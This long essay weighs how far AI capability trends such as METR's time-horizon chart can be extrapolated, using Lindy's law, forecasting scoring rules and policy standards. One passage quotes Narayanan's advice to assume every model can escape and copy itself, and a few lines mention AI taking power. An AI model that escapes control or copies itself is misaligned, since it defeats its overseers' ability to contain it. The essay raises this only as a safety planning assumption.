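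This is a good answer to people who say only that every exponential becomes an S-curve. But under the same formula, a seven-year-old trend has only an even chance of lasting another seven years, so someone who is sure that the curve will reach a given height in 2033 has to justify that view as much as someone who is sure that it won't.

The 22% also depends on which version of Lindy's law one uses. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that either the median or the mean remaining life of a thing can equal its age at every age, but not both. Alexander's figure uses the median version. In the mean version, the chance of surviving t more years is the square of T/(T + t), so the chance of ending within two years rises to 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

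### When did the trend start?

The choice of start date matters even more. A week later, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* listed landmarks on the way to today's models, several of which could count as the start of the trend.

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | about 70 years | 3% | 7% |
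| Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 26% |
| Start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 33% | 56% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

Alexander's rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, which was less than two years before he wrote. By his rule, the chance of a change within two years was slightly more than half.

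That figure supports doubters less than it seems to, because a trend can also change by speeding up, as it did last time. Even a short continuation would matter, since at four months per doubling, two more years would multiply the time horizon by 64, from a working week to more than a working year.

The formula doesn't have to count in years, either. Ord notes that the same effect can appear in other quantities that build up over time. Suppose we measure the trend's age by the total computing power developers have used, and that this total grows fourfold a year. Developers would then use 15 times as much in the next two years as in all the years before, and the formula would give a 94% chance that the trend ends in that time. I don't think anyone should believe this figure, but someone who knew nothing about AI would have no reason to prefer counting in years.

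### When the formula fails

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who popularised the formula, tested it on the 44 plays running on Broadway on one day in 1993. All 42 that had closed by 2016 had runs within his 95% range. But that range for the remaining time extends from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For a seven-year-old trend, that is between about two more months and 273 more years, a range that will rarely be wrong but is too wide to help with most decisions.

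The forum post *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tried a stricter test on the wooden carts that bathers used to change in, which were in use for about 185 years. Doubling the carts' age gave their lifespan to within 25% for only about a quarter of that time. The result would be the same for anything that has ended, because twice its age is within 25% of its full lifespan only when it is between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through its life.

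Caves (2000) makes a better objection in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. If the formula applied to everything, it would give a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves shows that the formula is valid only for someone who has no idea how long such things usually last. Ord likewise writes that one of the main arguments for the formula depends on "knowing exactly nothing".

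Marcus made his comparison with a baby's weight a few days before Alexander's post. Like Caves's birthday party example, it works because the time scale is familiar.

The baby's chart would also have shown the slowdown early. A typical baby doubles its birth weight in about five months but takes a year to triple it, so the curve bends after fewer than two doublings. METR's time horizon has gone from two seconds to about a working week, which is 16 doublings, and its curve has so far bent only upwards. There may still be a ceiling, but this difference makes the baby a poor guide to where it is.

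The comparison works much better for the projection Marcus first applied it to, which had Anthropic earning $2 trillion in 2030. That is more than twice the sales of any company today, and economists can estimate the limit set by customers' budgets.

Marcus also guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI can do. This guess is more useful than an analogy because it can be proved wrong and bears directly on whether a long time horizon means that AI can replace workers.

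### Which height matters?

Alexander's challenge assumes that someone can mark the frightening level on the chart. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, deny this. They accept that short extensions often work, but think nobody knows how high the line must go before AI could kill everyone. Better algorithms could also make the chart irrelevant before the line reaches that level.

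A person who gives a date for dangerous AI and a person who says it is far away both need to know how high the trend must rise before AI becomes dangerous, which adds to what each has to justify.

When growth is exponential, even large uncertainty about the dangerous time horizon adds only modest uncertainty about the date. Suppose the dangerous time horizon could be anywhere between 100 and 10,000 hours. That range is a factor of 100, or about 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the date is uncertain by only a little over two years. It is harder to know whether any time horizon is enough. If taking power or running a company requires an ability that software tasks don't test, AI could reach every time horizon on the chart without having it.

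### Is the chart a fair warning?

A chart that gives no date might still be a useful warning. People usually compare such charts to the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Charles David Keeling began in Hawaii in 1958. Jacob Steinhardt (2026), in *Building technology to drive AI governance*, argues that such measurements became a foundation of climate policy and that AI needs similar ones to guide strategy. He cites METR's time horizon as a compelling example. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, builds tools for evaluating AI, so he has an interest in measurement being seen as important, but his climate history is sound.

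Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart with helping to start the campaign for an AI slowdown, and name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Sanders among those it influenced. But they object that a time horizon, unlike the Keeling curve, is a statistical estimate.

That objection is not enough on its own, because governments act on statistical estimates all the time, including inflation and the average temperature of the planet. A stronger objection is that a rise of ten parts per million means the same amount of extra carbon dioxide anywhere on the Keeling curve, while a tenfold rise in time horizon can be easy or hard for AI depending on where it starts. Measuring carbon dioxide also doesn't change its level, whereas AI companies train their models on tasks like those in the tests, which *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) compares to schools teaching to the test.

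Scientists understood how carbon dioxide warms the planet before Keeling took his first reading, so his curve showed how fast a known cause was growing. Steinhardt concedes that the right thing to measure for AI is "less obvious", and this is the largest difference between the two cases.

METR's chart is therefore a fair warning that AI is changing fast, but weak evidence of any particular harm. It doesn't need to be precise to serve as a general warning. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the current point, since it hardly matters whether the best model's time horizon is 12 hours or 16. At four months per doubling, the difference is less than two months of progress.

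### Do known causes shift the burden?

The Foundation for American Innovation compares people who doubt the trend to people who ignore a tsunami forecast, and calls the habit of underestimating AI "exponential blindness". The experiments on exponential growth did find such a bias, but that doesn't mean this particular curve will continue. Ignoring a tsunami forecast is foolish because forecasters know how waves travel, so the comparison holds only if the people extending the AI trend have similar knowledge of what drives it.

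Past failures don't settle who has to justify their view either. Alexander lists people who wrongly predicted that a trend would level off, including forecasters of birth rates and solar power, as well as Ge and colleagues. He could have made an equally embarrassing list of people who wrongly expected internet traffic or electricity demand to keep growing at the old rate.

Knowing what causes a trend is better evidence than a default estimate, and some of the causes of AI progress are known. Alexander reports that forecasters who study AI's inputs expect the current pace of scaling to last another few years, a more cautious figure than his default of seven. Arithmetic supports them. If the largest training run costs $1 billion today and the cost triples every year, it will cost $81 billion in four years and about $2.2 trillion in seven, which is more than most countries produce in a year.

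Exponentially growing costs also undermine Lindy's law. Ord shows that the law can hold even if a thing becomes steadily more likely to fail as it ages, but not if that risk grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age. When spending grows exponentially, the risk of running out of money or electricity may well do the same.

Anyone who extends the AI trend for seven years has to say what will replace the growth in spending. Candidates include better algorithms and AI that speeds up its own development. But saying that these will sustain the trend is a claim about causes, and it needs evidence just as a predicted plateau does.

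Doubters can meet Alexander's demand in the same way. The forum post *METR time horizons* did so by basing its predicted slowdown on the growing cost of reinforcement learning. Even with that slowdown, it put the median wait for artificial general intelligence at three years.

Alexander also asks doubters whether they know the AI Futures Project's model. The question is reasonable, but the model relies partly on the chart. In early 2026 the project moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it had switched to METR's updated time horizons.

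### Acting on a weak forecast

Someone who accepts all these doubts can still want to act. Karnofsky argues that well-researched estimates deserve attention even when they involve a lot of guesswork. Whether he is right depends on the downsides of the action.

In the table of start dates, the chance that the trend lasts at least five more years ranges from 29% to 93%. Suppose such a continuation has a one in ten chance of leading to a disaster that costs $100 billion. The chance of the disaster is then between about 3% and 9%. A $1 billion precaution that prevents it is worth buying anywhere in that range, because it pays off at any chance above 1%. A $5 billion precaution pays off only if the chance is above 5%, so the decision depends on the start date, which nobody can settle.

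A weak forecast can therefore justify measures that impose little burden, such as letting outside evaluators test models, but a ban on new data centres needs a much better one. In either case, it is dishonest for an advocate to present a 3% chance as "AI will". High stakes don't make up for a weak forecast either. Karnofsky points out that people throughout history have claimed that their cause was hugely important, and most of them must have been wrong.

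Some precautions don't depend on a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, which is useful because experts disagree widely about the date. Ord contrasts Amodei, who expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, with the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the world slowly, tells Cotra that developers should assume every model can escape and copy itself, so that safety never depends on this being difficult. But he warns that some safety measures make society more fragile. If they stop weak models from spreading, nobody builds up defences, and the first model to get out may be a very strong one.

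## What should a forecaster show so that others can judge an extrapolation?

If a ban on data centres needs a better forecast than a safety test does, officials have to tell good extrapolations from poor ones before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers have compared forecasting methods for decades, and most of what they recommend is inexpensive. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) turns the advice into a checklist of 28 guidelines. Of the 105 papers it identifies with experimental comparisons, 102 supported the guidelines. On average, ignoring a guideline raised forecast error by more than 40%.

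Those totals make the evidence look stronger than it is. Armstrong and colleagues chose and summarised the papers themselves. Seven of the guidelines had no experimental comparisons to support them, and several others had only one. *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary, accepts the main ideas but describes them as suited to the "average" situation, which AI may not be. The nine standards below therefore rest partly on measured gains in accuracy and partly on ordinary reasoning. They apply equally to extending a curve upwards and to predicting a plateau.

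### Making a claim that can fail

A forecaster should name the quantity, the date and a range with a probability. Small changes in how the quantity is defined can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, compares two questions from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

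A forecaster should also say which stage a predicted date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first system with an ability, its spread into ordinary use, and a measurable effect on the economy. These stages can be far apart. American factories took two to four decades to become noticeably more productive after they began to adopt electricity. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

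The forecaster should then say in advance what result would count against the forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over 20 years. When their predictions failed, many said they had been nearly right, or wrong only about the timing. Naming that result beforehand removes those excuses. Thinking about how the forecast could fail may also improve it a little. In one experiment that Armstrong and colleagues describe, people who wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong made errors 4% smaller than those of people who gave no reasons. Writing down reasons in favour hardly helped.

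### Scoring a range

The Brier score suits events that either happen or don't, but an extrapolation usually gives a range. A proper scoring rule for ranges is the interval score. For a range that should contain the outcome with 60% probability, it is

score = width of the range + 5 × the distance by which the outcome misses it

A lower score is better. The 5 is 2 divided by 0.4, the probability that the outcome falls outside the range. To see why the rule rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster raises the top of the range slightly. The extra width always adds that amount to the score, but it reduces the penalty by five times as much whenever the outcome lies above the range. The two effects balance when the outcome has a one in five chance of lying above the range, so the forecaster gets the best score on average by putting the top there. The same reasoning determines where to put the bottom.

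Suppose three people forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. One gives Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours, another is more confident and gives a narrower range, and the third gives a wider one to avoid being wrong. The table gives the widths of the ranges and the sizes of the misses in doublings, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same anywhere on the scale.

| 60% range | Width in doublings | Score if the outcome is 20 hours | Score if it is 40 hours | Score if it is 160 hours |
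|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 hours | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| 18 to 24 hours | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| 1 to 1,000 hours | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The narrow range scores best if the outcome is 20 hours but does badly if it is 40. The huge range nearly always contains the outcome. It also nearly always scores worst, but it beats the others if something extraordinary happens. One result is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so people need to score many forecasts by the same rule.

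### Testing the curve before extending it

A forecaster who extends a curve should backtest it against rival curves, using data that none of the curves was fitted to. Armstrong and Green, in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, accept a study as evidence for a method only if it includes many forecasts of this kind. A forecaster can get this many from a single series by repeating the backtest from successive starting dates.

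Without a test on new data, a reported accuracy can be misleading. The computer scientist Eamonn Keogh told Armstrong and colleagues about a research group that claimed 68% accuracy in its predictions. Keogh sent the group "stock" data that was really a random walk, a series in which each step is independent of the last, and the group again reported 68%.

Armstrong and colleagues also recommend comparing every forecast with a simple benchmark, often the assumption that nothing will change. This benchmark is too easy to beat for AI time horizons, because the record has risen so quickly that almost any upward curve is more accurate than a flat line. A better test is whether a new curve forecasts more accurately than the old trend line.

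The forecaster should use the longest relevant series and limit the horizon to what the data can support. One study that Armstrong and colleagues cite predicted rising fertility from five years of data and falling fertility from thirty. If the horizon is longer than the record, they advise damping the trend, which means letting growth fade with distance, or averaging it with trends in similar series. When researchers used 13 weeks of sales to forecast a new drug's first year, using the average growth of similar products cut the error by 43%. Armstrong and colleagues found no other comparison for this guideline, though it is consistent with how forecast errors grow once the horizon exceeds the length of the record.

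For AI, trends fitted to the longest series have recently given worse forecasts than trends fitted to the last two years of data. A careful forecaster would show the forecast dates from both and trust the recent trend for only a year or two ahead.

Damping reduced forecast errors by 12% on average in eight papers, but Armstrong and colleagues warn against it where known causes keep a trend going, as with Moore's law. Doubters therefore can't justify a plateau by citing damping alone. Armstrong and colleagues call a forecast conservative if it agrees with what people already know, and such a forecast can predict a large change.

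The forecaster should also check several independent trends. Combining forecasts from different extrapolation methods cut errors by 16% on average in five studies. Sarma and colleagues think that agreement between separate trends should raise confidence and disagreement should lower it. But they warn that people who forecast AI share social circles and incentives, so they may make the same errors. A benchmark trend and a measurement of work inside companies would be a better pair than two benchmark scores for the same models, which are hardly independent.

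### Connecting the chart to the world

A forecaster should state the assumption that links the curve to the predicted outcome separately, with its own evidence and probability. Someone who is 80% sure that a curve will reach a certain level, and 50% sure that reaching it would mean a job is automated, should give automation a probability of 40%. Speakers who leave out the second step usually talk as though the probability were 80%.

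In a January note for METR, Thomas Kwa describes the evidence needed for one such link. To estimate a research speedup from time horizons, someone would have to measure how long people spend prompting an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, for tasks and models with different horizons. That would take screen recordings or detailed logs from coding tools. It is much more work than drawing a trend line, which is probably why few people have done it.

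### Letting other people check

Publishing the data and code lets critics do part of the testing. Ge and colleagues could challenge METR's exponential because METR had put its results online, and Fithian and Nguyen used its public data to improve the estimates. Openness may also go with accuracy. In a study of election polls, pollsters who reported their methods more fully tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.51), though this may be only because careful pollsters do both well.

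Forecasters should disclose their interests for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The National Research Council tells forecasters to expect bias in data from people who care how others read it. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their own review, which is a good example to follow.

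Armstrong and colleagues would go further by hiding the purpose of a forecast from the people making it and having them sign ethics statements before and after. Hiding the purpose won't work for AI, because every forecaster knows what the argument is about, but signing a statement of interests would be easy.

Finally, forecasters should score their old forecasts, because without scores audiences have little to judge a forecaster by except how confident they sound. Nobody can yet score predictions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most valuable work at least as well as people. An analysis of 95 older predictions about when advanced AI would arrive found that expert predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed.

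### Four statements, nine standards

The table applies the standards to Sanders's sentence in the Senate, Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, the S-curve paper and METR's own trend.

| Standard | Sanders, February 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | METR, trend to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity, date and range | Task length with no success rate; no date or range | Longest 50% horizon reported by 31 December 2026; 15 to 40 hours | 50% horizon; the curve bends on a given day; no range | 50% horizon of 167 hours, about 2030; the original paper gives an 80% range |
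| Result that would count against it | None | A horizon outside the range | None named, though the curve has a ceiling | None named, though the range implies one |
| Test on unseen data | None | None; judgment added to a trend | None; compares curves on the data used to fit them | None in the original paper; compares curves on the data used to fit them |
| Horizon and data | No end date | 1 year ahead from 7 years of data | 3 years ahead from 7 years | 5 years ahead from 6 years |
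| Independent trends | None for task length | Also forecasts Epoch AI's index | METR's data only | Another software test, which gave a faster pace |
| Linking assumption | Unstated | Not needed, because the forecast is only about the chart | Not needed for the curve | Stated, with little evidence |
| Data and code | Names METR, whose data are public | METR's data are public | Public | Public |
| Interests | Political campaign against AI billionaires | Now works at METR, which measures the outcome | University researchers | Depends on donations; gets free computing credits from AI companies |
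| Return to the forecast | Nothing to score | After seven weeks | Abstract hardly changed after new models passed the ceiling | Revisited after nine months, without a score |

The doubling Sanders cited is evidence about software tests, but he used it as rhetoric. In the Congressional Record transcript, he says "doubling" twice for emphasis and goes straight on to company spending and lost jobs, without connecting them. He had better evidence about jobs in the same speech, a Stanford study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. That study measured what he was worried about, although other causes may explain part of the fall.

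Cotra's forecast is nearly all evidence. Its weak point is the upper end, which Cotra expected to be too long for METR to measure accurately, so scoring it may depend on judgment. Cotra also forecast a score of 169 on Epoch AI's index, which avoids this problem. The record was then 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, so 169 simply extends the trend. By June the record had reached 162.5.

Ge and colleagues give good evidence that the early data are consistent with more than one future, but their precision and their conclusion are rhetorical. They date the bend to a particular day without giving a range. Near the beginning they call continued exponential growth "a plausible viewpoint", but by the end they argue from the same data that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear".

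METR's statement meets most of the standards, but Kwa was generous in assessing it. He begins the January note by saying that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. That is one doubling every three and a half months, whereas the paper's trend of one doubling every seven months would have given about 2.4-fold growth. He still stands by the long-run trend and says the paper "did well". This was defensible in January, because the low end of the newest model's interval was only 2.2 times the starting horizon. But if Kwa had scored the trend line, readers would have seen at once that its central estimate was too slow.

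### Can anyone score a long-range claim in time?

People have to act on a forecast about 2040 long before they know the outcome, but most long-range claims also imply something that can be checked sooner. By November 2026, the reported time horizons were already far above METR's trend to 2030, which showed years early that the trend's pace was too slow. Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI agents might do week-long projects by the late 2020s on the old trend, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continued. Readers could check the faster version within months, and it was right if the reported horizon holds up.

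Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined "powerful AI" precisely enough to test the prediction and put the chance of it coming true at about 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but said the company should also have predicted what would happen along the way. Such predictions are the best answer to the objection.

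Short-range predictions are not a complete test. Next year's score can't distinguish an exponential from an S-curve with a distant ceiling, and skill at short-range questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. If nothing observable distinguishes two long-range claims, their supporters should present them as scenarios. Planners can still use scenarios. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

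### Do caveats survive sharing?

METR published its warnings, but most people who repeated the trend left them out. O'Neill and colleagues redrew it as a chart of "model capabilities". A forecaster can't prevent that, and it would be unfair to blame METR for how others label their charts.

But forecasters control the picture. They can write "hours of human software work, 50% success" on the axis, draw the range as a band, and switch from a solid line to a dashed one at the last measurement. Someone would have to remove these deliberately, whereas a caveat on page 20 is lost when the chart is shared without the report. Before publishing, forecasters can look at the image alone and ask whether a stranger would draw a conclusion that the data don't support. People who repost or redraw a chart should meet the same standards as the person who made it.

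### Do strict standards favour doing nothing?

A forecasting checklist can mislead people who treat it as a count of broken rules. Armstrong and colleagues unintentionally give an example. They cite an audit by Armstrong and Green, which found that the UN's climate panel broke 72 of 89 relevant forecasting principles in its 2007 report, and they call the panel's methods invalid as a basis for costly policies. But the panel projected warming of about 0.2°C a decade for the next two decades, and the planet has since warmed at least that fast. The audit gave too little weight to the well-established physics of how carbon dioxide warms the planet. By Armstrong and colleagues' own definition, a forecast that agrees with that physics is conservative.

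So officials should use these standards to decide how much weight a forecast gets, including the forecast behind a decision not to act. A forecast that nothing much will change also has a quantity, a date and a record, and for AI time horizons that record is very poor. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, describe the conservative approach as mainly extrapolating from the present. That approach gives little warning of sudden breaks in either direction.

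Sarma and colleagues warn that late preparation could leave dangerous systems in use without safeguards, while premature rules could favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, a loss nobody could count. They recommend starting with measures that are useful on any timeline, such as government expertise in testing AI, and agreeing in advance on signs that would prompt a rethink. One of their signs is AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own. This sign is sensible but needs a success rate, because on METR's tests the best models may be only a doubling or so away from two working weeks at 50% success, and much further away at 98%.

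### Advice for readers, journalists and officials

Readers can ask what value the speaker expects the same measure to have in a year. Someone who can't answer is offering an opinion, which may be worth hearing but isn't a forecast. In *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), Armstrong and colleagues say that people with no training can use their checklist to identify biased forecasts with little effort. They have an interest in promoting their checklist, but asking for next year's number takes only a few seconds.

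Journalists should state the kind of task, the success rate and the period the trend covers in the same sentence as the doubling time. "The length of software tasks that AI completes half the time has doubled about every four months since 2024" would have been accurate when Sanders spoke, and is short enough for a speech. Journalists should also ask forecasters what they predicted last year, and tell readers what a chart's maker sells or campaigns for.

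Officials can ask for conditional forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues think would be more useful to them. The date when AI will reach some level isn't enough for a minister to decide what to do, but an estimate of how limits on computing power would change that date might be. Officials should base rules about dangerous abilities on what models can demonstrably do, and apply those rules before companies release the models. Governments can base help for workers on measured changes in jobs and wages, provided they have set up the programmes and the money beforehand. Officials should also write down who will measure whatever triggers each policy, and choose someone who doesn't work for the companies whose progress is being measured.
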